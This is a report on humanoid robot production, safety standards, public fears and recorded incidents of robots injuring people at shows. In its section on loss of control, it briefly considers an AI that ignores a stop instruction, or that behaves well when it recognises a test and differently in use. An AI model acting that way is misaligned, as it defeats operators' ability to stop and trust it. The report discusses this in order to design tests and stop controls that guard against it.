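# Public concern about mass-produced humanoid robots and whether they can be made safe

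## Humanoid robots and how the safety of a machine is normally shown

A humanoid robot is a mobile robot shaped roughly like a person, with a torso, arms and usually two legs. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, written in 1920. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) recounts that Čapek took the word from a Czech term for forced labour, and that the artificial workers in the play end up rebelling. For most of the following century, real humanoid robots were laboratory projects. Factories now make them by the thousand, and a growing share go to shops, theme parks and homes, where the people nearby have had no training in how to behave around them.

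### What a humanoid consists of

*Humanoid Robots 2026*, by the consulting firm Roland Berger, divides the hardware into a skeleton, actuators, hands, a perception system, computers and an energy supply. Actuators are the motors and gears that move the joints. An actuator strong enough to lift a full crate can also injure someone, so the parts that make the robot useful also cause much of the danger. The perception system includes cameras and other sensors that locate objects and people, while sensors inside the body measure its tilt and the position of each joint. A battery powers all of this and adds weight. Some models now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kg), Mint reported in July 2026.

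One of the two kinds of software that run on this hardware is the balance controller, which keeps a legged robot upright. It reads the robot's tilt and joint positions many times a second and adjusts the force of each motor. The controller is now often a neural network trained in simulation. A legged robot is dynamically stable, meaning that it stays upright only while it has power and active control. Cutting the power, the usual way to make a machine safe, can therefore make the robot fall on someone standing beside it. Some makers avoid this problem by building robots without legs. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics of its robots in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low.

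The second piece of software is the robot foundation model, a large trained model that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot actions. A welding robot in a car plant repeats a fixed program, but a humanoid with a foundation model chooses its actions by statistical likelihood, so the same instruction in a slightly different room can produce a different movement. Engineers therefore cannot write out in advance everything the robot will do, and the usual proof of safety relies heavily on their doing so.

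Humanoid robots are often teleoperated, meaning that a person controls them from a distance. Makers use teleoperation both to collect training data and to complete tasks that the software cannot yet manage. Interact Analysis expects most near-term deployments to stay semi-autonomous, with human operators or fixed rules handling certain tasks (*Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited*, 2026). When an operator controls the robot, its safety depends partly on the network connection and on how closely the operator is paying attention.

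### How many there are, and who makes them

Published counts of humanoid robots differ, mostly because firms count different things. Rachman and colleagues report that about 2,500 robots were shipped in 2024, while Interact Analysis puts production that year at fewer than 2,000.

Estimates for 2025 vary more widely. The research firm Omdia estimated about 13,000 shipments, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026), while IDC estimated about 18,000, according to Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* counted installations instead, and Interact Analysis counted more than 20,000 robots produced. A round figure of 15,000 "sold" in 2025 is a reasonable midpoint of the shipment and installation estimates,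 but none of these firms counted 15,000 sales. The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 sales, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Its tally excludes consumer and military robots and requires that the machines operate autonomously, but not that they have legs.

The count for a single company can vary substantially with the definition used. Omdia credited the Chinese maker Unitree with 4,200 humanoids in 2025. In a public correction, Unitree (2026) said it had delivered more than 5,500 to end customers and produced more than 6,500.

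Rachman and colleagues' figure of 82,000 shipments in 2026 is a forecast from the market research firm Yano Research, and it looks high. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 22,000 robots shipped in the first half of the year, and ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) gives Counterpoint's total for the first nine months as just over 38,000. To reach 82,000, makers would have to ship about 44,000 in the last quarter, nearly three times as many as in the third. Counterpoint itself forecasts a little over 50,000 for the year.

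Chinese industry bodies report much larger numbers, though. One alliance claims that Chinese vendors alone shipped over 30,000 robots in the first half, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a figure above 40,000 from another. If the highest count is right, shipments are about on course to reach 82,000. The disagreement makes it hard to calculate an accident rate, which requires dividing accidents by the number of robots or, better, by hours of operation. The number of robots is currently uncertain by a factor of two, and nobody publishes the hours.

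All the counts agree that most humanoid robots come from China. Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to data reported by GDN Online (2026). By Counterpoint's figures, AgiBot shipped about 9,700 and Unitree more than 7,000, with Galbot, UBTECH and Leju Robotics far behind. UDN's *TrendForce：今年中國人形機器人產量年增94% 宇樹智元拿下八成市場* (2026) reports that Unitree has committed to a capacity of 75,000 humanoids a year. The better-known Western makers, including Tesla, Figure AI, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and 1X, build far fewer. According to Digital Trends, the United States has closed its market to new foreign-made models, but models already on sale there and imports for research are exempt.

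### Where they work now

Most humanoid robots so far have been used for research and performance. Interact Analysis estimates that only about a tenth of those produced in 2025 did any real-world job. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were still for entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data. Roughly 19% were for service and guidance, 13% for manufacturing and 5% for warehousing.

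Factories use few humanoid robots and mostly keep them apart from people. Susanne Bieller, the robotics federation's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers run pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of robots. At one auto-parts factory, Agility's robots work inside a Plexiglas cage. Home use is at an even earlier stage. Fortune (2026) describes a household robot that sorts shoes, folds clothes and changes rubbish bags alongside a human cleaner. The customer thought it was not very efficient and rather too big for a small house.

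During 2026 the balance shifted toward places open to the public, which supplied most of the third quarter's growth, ITHome reports from Counterpoint's data. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year, and Galbot's pharmacy robots have moved from trials into daily operation. Meanwhile, factories and warehouses were still testing whether the robots could do the work. For a safety engineer, this order is awkward because some humanoids are going to the public first, whereas industrial robots spent decades behind fences, among trained staff, before anyone let them near the public.

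Forecasts for later years differ too much to be reliable. In July 2024 Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) put 2030 shipments at 38,000, which the industry passed in the first nine months of 2026. Current forecasts for 2030 range from half a million a year (Smart Analytics Global) to more than 750,000 (IDC, in UDN's *IDC上半年全球人形機器人出貨量近2.5萬台* (2026)) and 1.2 million (Bank of America). I-Connect007 reports that Berg Insight expects 26 million a year by 2040, but that forecast starts from an estimate of 16,000 for 2026, which was out of date by midsummer. Morgan Stanley's projection of a billion by 2050 is for all the robots in place by then, not for one year's shipments. Rachman and colleagues call the long-range numbers "wildly speculative", which seems fair. A regulator can rely on the current figures, which show a fleet in the tens of thousands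 growing severalfold a year.

### How engineers show that a machine is safe

The international standard ISO 12100 sets out the established procedure for machinery safety. Engineers first list the hazards, which are possible sources of harm, such as a moving arm, a hot surface or a heavy body that can topple. They then estimate the risk from each hazard, which combines how severe the harm could be with how likely it is. To judge the likelihood, they ask how often and for how long people are exposed, and whether a person could get out of the way.

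Engineers then reduce the risk in a fixed order. They start with the design, for example by choosing a lighter arm, a weaker motor or a gap too wide to trap a finger, because nobody can forget such a measure or switch it off. Next they add guards and protective devices, such as a fence or a laser scanner that stops the machine when someone comes close. Warnings, instructions and training come last because they work only if people read and remember them. After each round, the engineers assess the remaining risk, and they repeat the process until that risk is acceptable.

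The second step of this scheme suits humanoids poorly. The commercial reason for the human shape is that the robot can work in rooms that people use, and a fence removes most of that advantage. Without a fence, safety depends more on limiting the robot's strength and speed by design, and on protective devices that rely on sensors and software.

Engineers call each such protective action a safety function, such as stopping when a person enters a zone or holding an arm below a set speed. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system carrying out these functions when needed. When something goes wrong, the system usually puts the machine into a safe state, which for a bench saw means switched off.

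Any device can fail, so the standard ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of safety functions in five performance levels (PL), from a to e. The grades are based on PFHd, the probability per hour of a dangerous failure of the safety function. A failure counts as "dangerous" if the protective action would not work when someone needed it. It leads to an injury only if someone needs the protection before the fault is found.

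| Performance level | PFHd | Roughly one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |

The answers about severity, exposure and avoidance determine which level a safety function needs. Suppose a robot arm can break a bone. If it stands in a closed cell that a technician enters once a week, and the technician can easily step back from it, the standard's decision chart leads to PL c. If the same arm works in a pharmacy aisle, where customers pass all day and an elderly one could hardly dodge it, the chart leads to PL e, for which the tolerable failure rate is at least ten times lower.

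The example also shows the limits of existing practice. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-year evaluation of service robots in a park, a pedestrian underpass and a public library. It points out that most of the applicable standards come from industry and are suited to healthy working adults who have been told about the risks of their workplace. A park contains children and frail people who do not know what the robot can do and cannot avoid it. The standards also consider harm to a single person, not to a group.

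Memmesheimer and colleagues describe verification as usually having two phases, a review of the design documents or source code and practical experiments on the machine. Standards can specify these experiments in detail. One standard for laser scanners calls for test cylinders and cones in a black material that reflects 1.8% of the light, about as much as black corduroy trousers, because scanners are most likely to miss dark cloth. A standard for driverless trucks adds cylinders that represent a standing and a lying person.

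These methods work well for hazards that engineers can list and devices whose failures they can measure. They are much less useful when all of a robot's parts work but its software makes a bad choice. Rachman and colleagues open their essay with a care-home resident who asks a robot for a bath, "nice and toasty". A robot could scald the resident without a fault in any motor, sensor or emergency stop, and a PL e rating on its stop function would not prevent that. The research also has gaps. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concern physical safety, with much less on cybersecurity, standards or social effects.

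### What a clean test record proves

Engineers have to test for failures they cannot calculate, and the number of trials limits what a test can show. Under the rule of three, if no failure occurs in *n* independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

Suppose a robot hands a cup to a person 300 times and never pinches a finger. The rule of three puts the upper limit on its pinch rate at 3/300, or 1%. If the robot pinched a finger in 1% of handovers, the chance of 300 in a row without a pinch would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make that result even less likely. The test therefore rules out rates above 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, but the true rate could be anything below that. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because small error rates add up. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99%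 of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Most would be harmless, but the 300 trials don't show how many would not be.

The rule also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three hundred handovers of the same cup to the same engineer in the same light are little evidence of what will happen when a child grabs at the cup.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show by testing alone that a safety function meets the upper limit of PL d, one failure per million hours, a maker would need three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years of one robot running day and night. Engineers instead calculate PFHd from the known failure rates of components and from the way the circuit duplicates and checks them. Nobody has comparable failure data for a neural network's decisions, so the evidence for their safety has to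 come mainly from trials and from limits that other, simpler devices impose on the network.

### The form the final judgement takes

Many high-hazard industries bring calculations, design measures and test records together in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. British regulators have long required one from nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. For a humanoid, the top claim might be that a given model can restock shelves in a pharmacy during opening hours without an unacceptable risk to customers. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the robot will not fall on anyone and that its arm cannot strike hard enough to break a bone, each with its own tests or calculations. A critic can then challenge a particular step, for example by pointing out that the robot's fall test was done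 on dry floors but the shop's floor is wet every morning.

A safety case applies only to the use and place it states, so one written for the pharmacy does not cover a home with a toddler in it. It also no longer covers the pharmacy if the maker replaces the robot's foundation model overnight. The number of robots matters too, since a fault too rare to show up in ten robots may injure someone every month in fifty thousand. Any humanoid should therefore be judged on whether it is safe enough for a particular use, near particular people, and in a particular number.

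## What people fear, and turning each fear into a claim that can be tested

Most people, like engineers, judge a robot by its task and its surroundings. Hexagon's *Robot anxiety is highest where robots are least visible* (2026) reports a survey in nine countries, in which 63% of adults were comfortable with robots in factories and warehouses, 46% in the home and 39% in classrooms. In an American poll that Semafor published in July 2026, most people accepted robots in a grocery store's stock room or loading dock, but only 39% did at the self-checkout. People apparently prefer robots to work out of sight, but much of the recent growth in humanoids has come from places open to the public.

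### What the surveys found

Hexagon, a measurement-technology company, asked people whether "I feel worried (something might go wrong)" described their feelings when they thought about robots. In the UK, 52% of adults said it did, the highest share in the nine countries surveyed. The figure was 45% in the United States, 44% in Germany and China, and 29% in South Korea. The adult figures come from 9,000 people, or about 1,000 per country, because half of the 18,000 people in Hexagon's advertised sample were children aged 8 to 18.

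Hexagon also asked what worried people most about the growing use of robots at work. Hacking or misuse that puts data and systems at risk came first, at 51%, followed by physical malfunction or harm and job losses, both at 41%. TechRadar's *New studies find Brits are the most anxious* reports similar British answers, with 53% naming hacking and 41% malfunction. Hexagon concludes that security is the biggest source of anxiety. The wording supports only a narrower claim about data and systems, because someone who fears for an employer's data may never have thought about a hijacked robot injuring anyone.

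Fears about robots at home are more personal. When YouGov asked Americans about household robots in January 2025, cost was the most common concern (60%), followed by reliability (49%), privacy and data security (48%) and safety for family members (43%). The question did not specify a humanoid, so some respondents may have been picturing a floor cleaner.

Surveys about robots in the home give different results. dpa-AFX's *Fast jeder Zweite will Roboter im Haushalt helfen lassen* (2026) reports that a German poll by Bitkom, the digital industry's association, found 48% of respondents open to an AI-controlled humanoid in their household and 47% against. In the same poll, 53% feared that humanoids would make them lose control over their own home, and 46% agreed that the more human a robot looks, the creepier it is. In the United States, Altman Solon's *Humanoid Home Robots* (2025) found that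 65% of consumers were interested in owning a home robot. MediaPost's *I, Consumer* reports from the same research that about half were concerned about the safety of a human-sized one. If both figures refer to the whole sample, at least about 15% of people were both interested and concerned.

*People Don't Want Humanoid Robots … Until This Happens* (Koetsier, 2026) reports the most negative figure, with 78% of people negative about humanoids for reasons that included job loss and feeling unsafe near them. Koetsier calls it a Forbes survey in a companion post. Koetsier's summary gives neither the sample nor the question, so the figure deserves less weight than its size suggests.

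The 78% and the results of a Polish survey from the same month could both be accurate, though they seem to contradict each other. Someone can dislike humanoids and still let one give out prices in a shop. In the Polish survey, only 11% of respondents wanted humanoids to do no work in shops, and e-biznes.pl's *79,6 proc. Polaków dopuściłoby roboty humanoidalne do pracy w sklepach* reports that 79.6% would allow at least one task. But even the most accepted task, giving out prices and product information, had the approval of only 32.4%, and the least accepted, settling complaints alone, had 9.1%. A manager at the firm behind the survey said in Rzeczpospolita's *Polacy chcą pomocy robotów w sklepach. Niewielu się ich boi* that it measured acceptance of particular tasks and did not ask people to choose between a robot and a human.

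| Survey | Date and sample | Subject | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagon | Oct–Nov 2025; 9,000 adults and 9,000 children in nine countries | Robots in general | A company that makes a humanoid |
| YouGov | January 2025; 1,247 US adults | Household robots | A polling firm |
| YouGov with Breakwater Strategy, in Semafor | July 2026; US, no sample size given | Robots in general | A polling firm and an advisory firm |
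| Bitkom, in dpa-AFX | Summer 2026; 1,159 people in Germany aged 16 or over | Humanoids at home | A digital industry association |
| Altman Solon | Published November 2025; over 1,000 US consumers | Home robots, including human-sized ones | A technology consultancy |
| UCE Research, in e-biznes.pl | September 2026; 1,011 Polish adults | Humanoids in shops | A pollster working with a firm in the humanoid market |
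| Survey reported by Koetsier | September 2026; no sample size given | Humanoids | Forbes, according to Koetsier |

Hexagon has the clearest commercial interest. It launched a humanoid called AEON in 2025, and BMW Group (2026) showed AEON when it announced that humanoids will work at its Leipzig plant. Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026) ends with its technology chief, Burkhard Boeckem, arguing that the path to adoption "runs through industry", which is the market AEON serves. An outside firm did the fieldwork, and the numbers may well be sound, but the interpretation needs checking. The main fears, though, don't depend on who pays for the survey. Dr Krpan, a researcher quoted in LSE's *What we feel about robots*, found that trust, privacy and harm came up repeatedly in a university study.

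### People who cannot step away

Polls measure how common a fear is but rarely record what people imagine happening. *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance* (Radka, Layne and Cakmak, 2025), a University of Washington study, looked for the reasons. Its 76 online participants saw AI-generated pictures of an older person getting help with eight tasks, such as dressing, cooking and climbing stairs. Each task appeared twice, once with a humanoid and once with a machine built for that task, such as a stairlift.

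In the first of two rounds, 45% of participants preferred a set of special-purpose machines overall and 37.5% preferred one humanoid. In the second, 58% preferred the special-purpose machines and about 36% the humanoid. Between 17% and 56% of participants in that round called the humanoid unacceptable, depending on the task. They objected most strongly to a humanoid carrying someone on the stairs. People thought it might stumble, "glitch" or run out of battery. Others worried that a stranger could control the robot over the internet, and one participant said its blank black face looked like a security camera.

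Most participants nevertheless found humanoids acceptable for at least some of the work, and they tended to agree that they would feel safe, except in the stairs task. But the researchers had told them to assume that the robots were "extensively tested" and approved by the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, and several participants gave this as their reason for trusting the robot. Their answers therefore show what people might accept once somebody has demonstrated that humanoids are safe, which nobody has yet done.

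The researchers also asked a separate panel of six people with disabilities, and all six said they would not want a humanoid's help with everyday tasks. One gave a reason that PC Gamer quoted in its headline, "It has to be 100 percent safe because I cannot escape it". The decision chart in ISO 13849-1 already takes into account whether a person can avoid the hazard. For a robot that can cause serious injury and works beside someone all day, it requires performance level d if that person can get out of the way in time, and the stricter level e if they can't.

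Testing cannot prove that a robot is "100 percent safe". A maker can do more for this panellist by changing the design, for example by giving the robot an arm too weak to break a bone or a stop control the person can use without their hands. Radka and colleagues also point out that the panellists already used robots for assistance, while the online participants were only imagining a six-foot machine in the room. Where the two groups disagree about care robots, the panel's view is better informed, though six people cannot represent everyone with a disability.

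### Whether meeting a robot removes the fear

Robot makers often say that people stop being afraid once they have met a robot. In TechRadar's *What the UK’s robot anxiety reveals about how automation will scale*, Hexagon's technology chief claims that people worry less when robots are more visible. Koetsier reports that 88% of the few people who had interacted with a humanoid had a positive experience. Their interest in buying one was nearly three times that of people who had seen humanoids only on screen.

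Hexagon's comparison between countries is weak evidence that exposure to robots reduces worry. British adults were the most worried, and only 30% of them had seen or used a robot in real life. But Workplace Insight's *The British seem more worried about robots than anybody else* gives that figure as 38% in Germany and 75% in China, and the same share of adults, 44%, was worried in both countries. Countries also differ in wealth, press coverage and the kinds of robots people meet, and any of these could affect the answers. Exposure seems to go more closely with enthusiasm. In China, 81% were excited about robots' future, and 63% would be comfortable with one at home, compared with 32% in Britain. Many Chinese adults must therefore have been both excited and worried.

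The 88% figure has a different weakness, self-selection. People who seek out a humanoid at a trade fair probably liked robots already. If everyone who had met one came from the 22% who were not negative, a result like 88% could appear without anyone changing their mind. Reader polls have a similar problem because they count only readers who care enough to vote. In one from Live Science's *'Maybe robots can maintain houseplants'*, 42% of more than 600 voters would let a humanoid do chores and 36% would not trust it.

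Better evidence comes from RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation that opened a free exhibition in an American shopping mall in summer 2025. About 10,000 people visited, and roughly a tenth of them drove Spot, a dog-like robot, around an obstacle course. Before and after driving, they rated how comfortable they would feel meeting a robot in a factory, home, hospital, office or disaster area. Comfort rose in all five settings by a small to moderate but statistically significant amount. Visitors who drove through a mock factory were an exception, probably because they were already comfortable with factory robots.

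The institute compared each driver's answers before and after driving, so a prior liking for robots cannot by itself explain the rise. That liking does limit who the result applies to, since nine in ten visitors did not take part and the most fearful people may never have come in. The institute mentions no comparison group that answered twice without driving, so some of the rise could come from a pleasant outing, the friendly experts on hand or a wish to please them. It surveyed drivers immediately after they drove and calls any long-term change in attitude "an open question".

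More importantly for humanoids, the visitors held the controls. Someone who steers a knee-high robot with large buttons has the control that people fear losing to a tall robot that chooses its own movements. Michael Szollosy, a robotics researcher quoted in Hexagon's release, says the fear often disappears when people meet a robot, but he similarly qualifies this with "especially a small, friendly one".

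Seeing robots on a screen may increase fear of them. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance by a Humanoid Robot* (2026), older people who walked with a humanoid guide had a less negative attitude to robots than younger participants in an earlier study. They also rated the forms of guidance with the most physical contact highest. The researchers suggest that the younger people were more negative because they see more clips of robots out of control. This explanation is a guess, because the two groups also differed in other ways, including the share of women.

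A short, friendly encounter with a robot probably makes willing people more comfortable, at least for a while. To learn whether this holds for humanoids, researchers would have to randomly assign people, including some who would not have volunteered, either to meet a humanoid that moves on its own or to see an unrelated exhibit. They would then have to ask everyone how comfortable they feel with humanoids, and ask again months later.

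Even if the effect is real, meeting a robot does not make it less dangerous. People's comfort cannot count as evidence in a safety case, and it may increase the risk if they stand closer. Jim Everett, a moral psychologist also quoted by Hexagon, says the aim should be "appropriate trust", meaning that people know when a system is useful and when to be cautious.

### Three kinds of loss of control

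The 53% of Germans who feared losing control over their home may have meant several different things. Suppose a humanoid in a pharmacy swings its arm into a customer. A joint sensor may have given a false reading, or the robot's AI may have mistaken the customer's hand for a box. Both are malfunctions, because the robot failed to do what its maker and operators intended. A stranger may instead have broken into the robot over the network and moved the arm, which is a takeover by an outsider. Conceivably, the AI could also have understood an instruction to stop but carried on in pursuit of some other goal, which would be an AI acting against its operators' instructions. Polls about AI and human survival concern this kind of failure on a far larger scale.

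A malfunction, an attacker or an AI that disobeys could each make a robot cause the same injury, but each needs different evidence. Worn parts and sensor faults occur at rates that engineers can measure, so thousands of hours of normal work are useful evidence about malfunctions. They are much weaker evidence about attacks, because an attacker looks for a weakness that normal work never exposes and may find it in every robot of the same model. If a disobedient AI can recognise a test, it may behave well during the test and differently in use, so even a long, spotless test record could be misleading.

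Most of the fears that people describe to researchers concern the first two kinds. Radka and colleagues quote remarks about robots that break down and robots that strangers control, but none about a robot defying an order. Hexagon says that machines "going rogue" are not the public's top concern, but its release gives no figure for that fear. The figure may be missing because of what the pollsters asked.

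Some dangers fall outside all three kinds. If an owner orders a robot to hit someone and it does, nobody has lost control of it. Protecting people then depends on limits that apply no matter who gives the orders. The same is true when a remote operator who is allowed to use the robot's cameras watches a family for amusement.

### From a fear to a claim

"Humanoids are dangerous" is hard to test because no single observation would prove it wrong. A testable claim specifies the robot, the place, the people nearby and a number that the robot could fail to meet. For example, a maker might claim that its robot falls less than once in 10,000 hours of work in a particular pharmacy. By the rule of three, the maker would need 30,000 hours without a fall to support this with 95% confidence. A hundred robots working day and night could log those hours in under two weeks, but the test floors would have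 to be as wet and crowded as the pharmacy's.

The numbers in the table below are illustrations of this kind and do not come from any standard.

| Fear | Testable claim | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| It will fall on someone | In the stated place, the robot falls less than once in 10,000 hours, and a fall does not seriously injure a person within reach | 30,000 representative hours without a fall; push, slip and power-loss tests; impact measurements on dummies |
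| It will strike a child | The arm cannot hit a child's head or chest harder than a stated injury limit, even if the cameras miss the child | Force measurements at a child's height and at full speed; trials with small, crouching and half-hidden dummies |
| It will misread an order | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 unclear or mistaken orders lead to a harmful action | 3,000 varied trials without a harmful action, in rooms and wordings that outsiders choose; separate tests of any device that limits the AI |
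| Someone will hack it | An outsider cannot move the robot or switch off its protective functions, and breaking into one robot does not open the others | Attacks by independent experts with ample time and access to the robot, repeated after each major update |
| It will spy on the household | Pictures and sound leave the robot only for purposes and recipients that the household has approved | Capture of all the robot's network traffic; an outside audit of stored data and of who has viewed it |
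| It will disobey | The AI does not act against its operators' instructions, even when it appears that nobody is checking, and the stop control works without its cooperation | Tests that the AI cannot tell from normal use; tests of the stop control while the AI commands the robot to keep moving |

The evidence in the first three rows can give a failure rate with a known margin of error. For hacking and disobedience, the evidence can disprove the claim but never fully prove it, so a maker also needs measures that limit the damage if the claim is wrong, such as a stop control that works independently of the AI.

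The claim about spying has to name who receives the data, because people are more willing to share it with some recipients than others. In a Japanese survey on home-care robots, Chiba University found that about 80% of users would share information such as vital signs and voice recordings with health professionals for research, but only 40–50% would share it with robotics companies. Robohub's *Humanoid home robots are on the market* explains that makers need large amounts of data from real homes to improve their robots, and that this data includes intimate details of people's lives.

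The table leaves out job loss, although it is among the most common worries, because a safety case cannot address it. In a March 2025 survey of 642 American adults by the Pittsburgh Robotics Network, an industry body, 53% thought robotics could lower household incomes (RoboticsTomorrow, *Americans See Promise in Robotics*, 2025). Semafor's poll found that Americans expect robots to start taking jobs within five years, though not their own. A robot that never hurts anyone could still replace a shop assistant, and might do so sooner because it is safe. Employers and governments need to address that worry.

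Someone must also choose the actual limit in each claim. One fall in 10,000 hours may sound rare, but 50,000 robots working ten hours a day would fall 50 times a day at that rate. Surveys are little help in choosing a limit because they measure how many people are worried, not how much risk those people would accept. In Hexagon's survey, 86% of adults wanted clear rules for what robots can and cannot do, but that result does not settle what the limits should be.

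## What the recorded incidents show

Humanoid robots have hurt several people, most of them spectators at shows. Most of the evidence comes from news reports and phone videos. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, both public, collect this coverage. The OECD's summaries are AI-generated, so they are useful for finding a case but are poor evidence of its cause.

For the seven cases in the table, press reports establish at least roughly where each one happened and what harm it did.

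| Date and place | Robot | What controlled it | Reported harm | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Nov 2025, science museum, Xiangyang, China | Unitree, model not stated | A worker with a remote control | Girl of five lost four teeth and needed three stitches | Operator error |
| Feb 2026, shopping plaza, Chengdu, China | Unidentified, about 1.6 m tall | A preset path, which it left | Elderly spectator knocked over and bruised | Unknown |
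| Early 2026, restaurant, Cupertino, California | Apparently an AgiBot X2 | A preprogrammed dance | Tableware scattered, no injury reported | Routine run too close to a table, possibly after an operator's slip |
| 21 March 2026, Shaanxi province, China | Probably a Unitree G1 | A programmed dance | Boy struck in the face | Routine run too close to people |
| 1 June 2026, amusement park, Urumqi, China | Probably a Unitree G1 | Unclear, during a martial arts show | Boy kicked in the abdomen, not seriously hurt | Probably a routine run too close to people |
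| 8 Oct 2026, live broadcast, Medellín, Colombia | Probably an EngineAI T800 | A programmed dance | Streamer knocked down without wounds, glass broken | Routine run too close to people |
| 22 Oct 2026, conference, Hangzhou, China | Unitree H2-X | Unclear, during a kung fu show | Part of the robot's leg came off, no injury reported | Mechanical failure |

### Routines run too close to people

A show robot usually performs a fixed routine of kicks, arm swings and other movements, and it may continue when a person is in the way. In Shaanxi, a robot's outstretched arms swung into a boy's face. NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China* reports that the robot was performing inside a cordoned-off area and continued its routine while handlers pulled at it. The cordon was evidently too close to the robot or too easy for it to cross.

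The exact location is uncertain. Gazeta.ru's *Танцующиий робот ударил ребенка на выставке в Китае* (2026) describes an exhibition, while OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) places the show in a shopping mall. The OECD summary also says the robot failed to detect the child, which may be true, but no account establishes that its person detection was running during the dance. According to Gazeta.ru, the maker had not commented a week later.

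A humanoid robot kicked a boy in Urumqi during a martial arts show with no clear barriers, and nobody has established the exact cause, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*. The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026) cites a Shanghai Daily report that the boy "was not seriously hurt", and adds that his mother complained that staff responded slowly. The subheading of Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026) says that, according to engineers, the robot worked "as intended". The article doesn't name any engineer who said this, so the remark does not help establish the cause.

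A robot dancing at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino slapped a table and sent chopsticks and sauce flying. The chain told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control", according to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*. The chain said staff had moved the robot closer to the table than usual because a guest asked them to. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026) reports that an employee told The Mercury News someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance mode. Both explanations could be correct, since a more vigorous dance needs more room.

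The difficulty of stopping the robot is more worrying than the spilled sauce. Three employees had to restrain it, and it kept marching in place while they held it, according to Fox LA's *'Unstoppable' dancing robot causes chaos at California restaurant*. The American Bazaar suggests that the robot may have had a kill switch that the staff did not know how to use. If so, the stop function could have met the strictest performance level without protecting anyone. The restaurant later stationed the robot at the door and took it out of the dance shows, according to 自由時報's *機器人大鬧美國海底撈拍桌狂舞 3員工攔不住* (2026).

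The Medellín robot belonged to Westcol, a Colombian streamer who had bought it for more than $100,000 to fight another robot at a boxing event. When Westcol put on music to show viewers that it could dance, the robot hit him in the back and knocked him down. Minutes later it broke a pane of glass. Infobae's *Robot de Westcol para ‘Stream Fighters 5’ lo golpeó por la espalda* (2026) reports that the robot follows commands people have loaded beforehand, and attributes the blow neither to a fault nor to a decision by the robot. La Kalle's *Robot humanoide de Westcol al parecer intentó atacar al influencer* reports that Westcol had already had to back away from the robot in late September as it threw punches and kicks, and that he had said mishandling it could endanger people nearby.

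Reports also disagree about which robot this was. Westcol called it a T800, a model from the Chinese company EngineAI, but the Russian article *Человекоподобный робот за $100 000 ударил человека, разбил стекло* calls it a Unitree G1. That is unlikely, because El Colombiano's *Westcol compró un robot humanoide de $330 millones* gives its height as almost 1.73 metres, and a G1 is 1.32 metres tall. 网易's *宇树机器人又伤人？* (2026) also says that a T800 caused an injury that people had wrongly blamed on Unitree, and it is most likely describing this incident. The Russian article suggests that poor sensing at short range was the cause, but it doesn't name anyone who examined the robot. Westcol was promoting an event and stood to gain from a viral clip, although none of these accounts presents evidence that he staged the fall.

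### An operator's mistake

The worst injury in the table was to a five-year-old girl visiting the Xiangyang museum with her kindergarten class. The children were standing around the robot when it took two steps forward, spun with one leg raised and kicked her in the mouth. 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026) reports that one tooth came out at once and three more followed. A museum official said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. The official also said the robot was still in training and rehearsal, which makes it harder to understand why the children were within its reach.

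The girl's mother said there was no solid barrier, warning line or attendant. In late August 2026, the company running the museum's services said it had settled with the family, and it confirmed that the robot was a Unitree. 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026) reports that the museum's robot shows have continued.

### Faults in the machine

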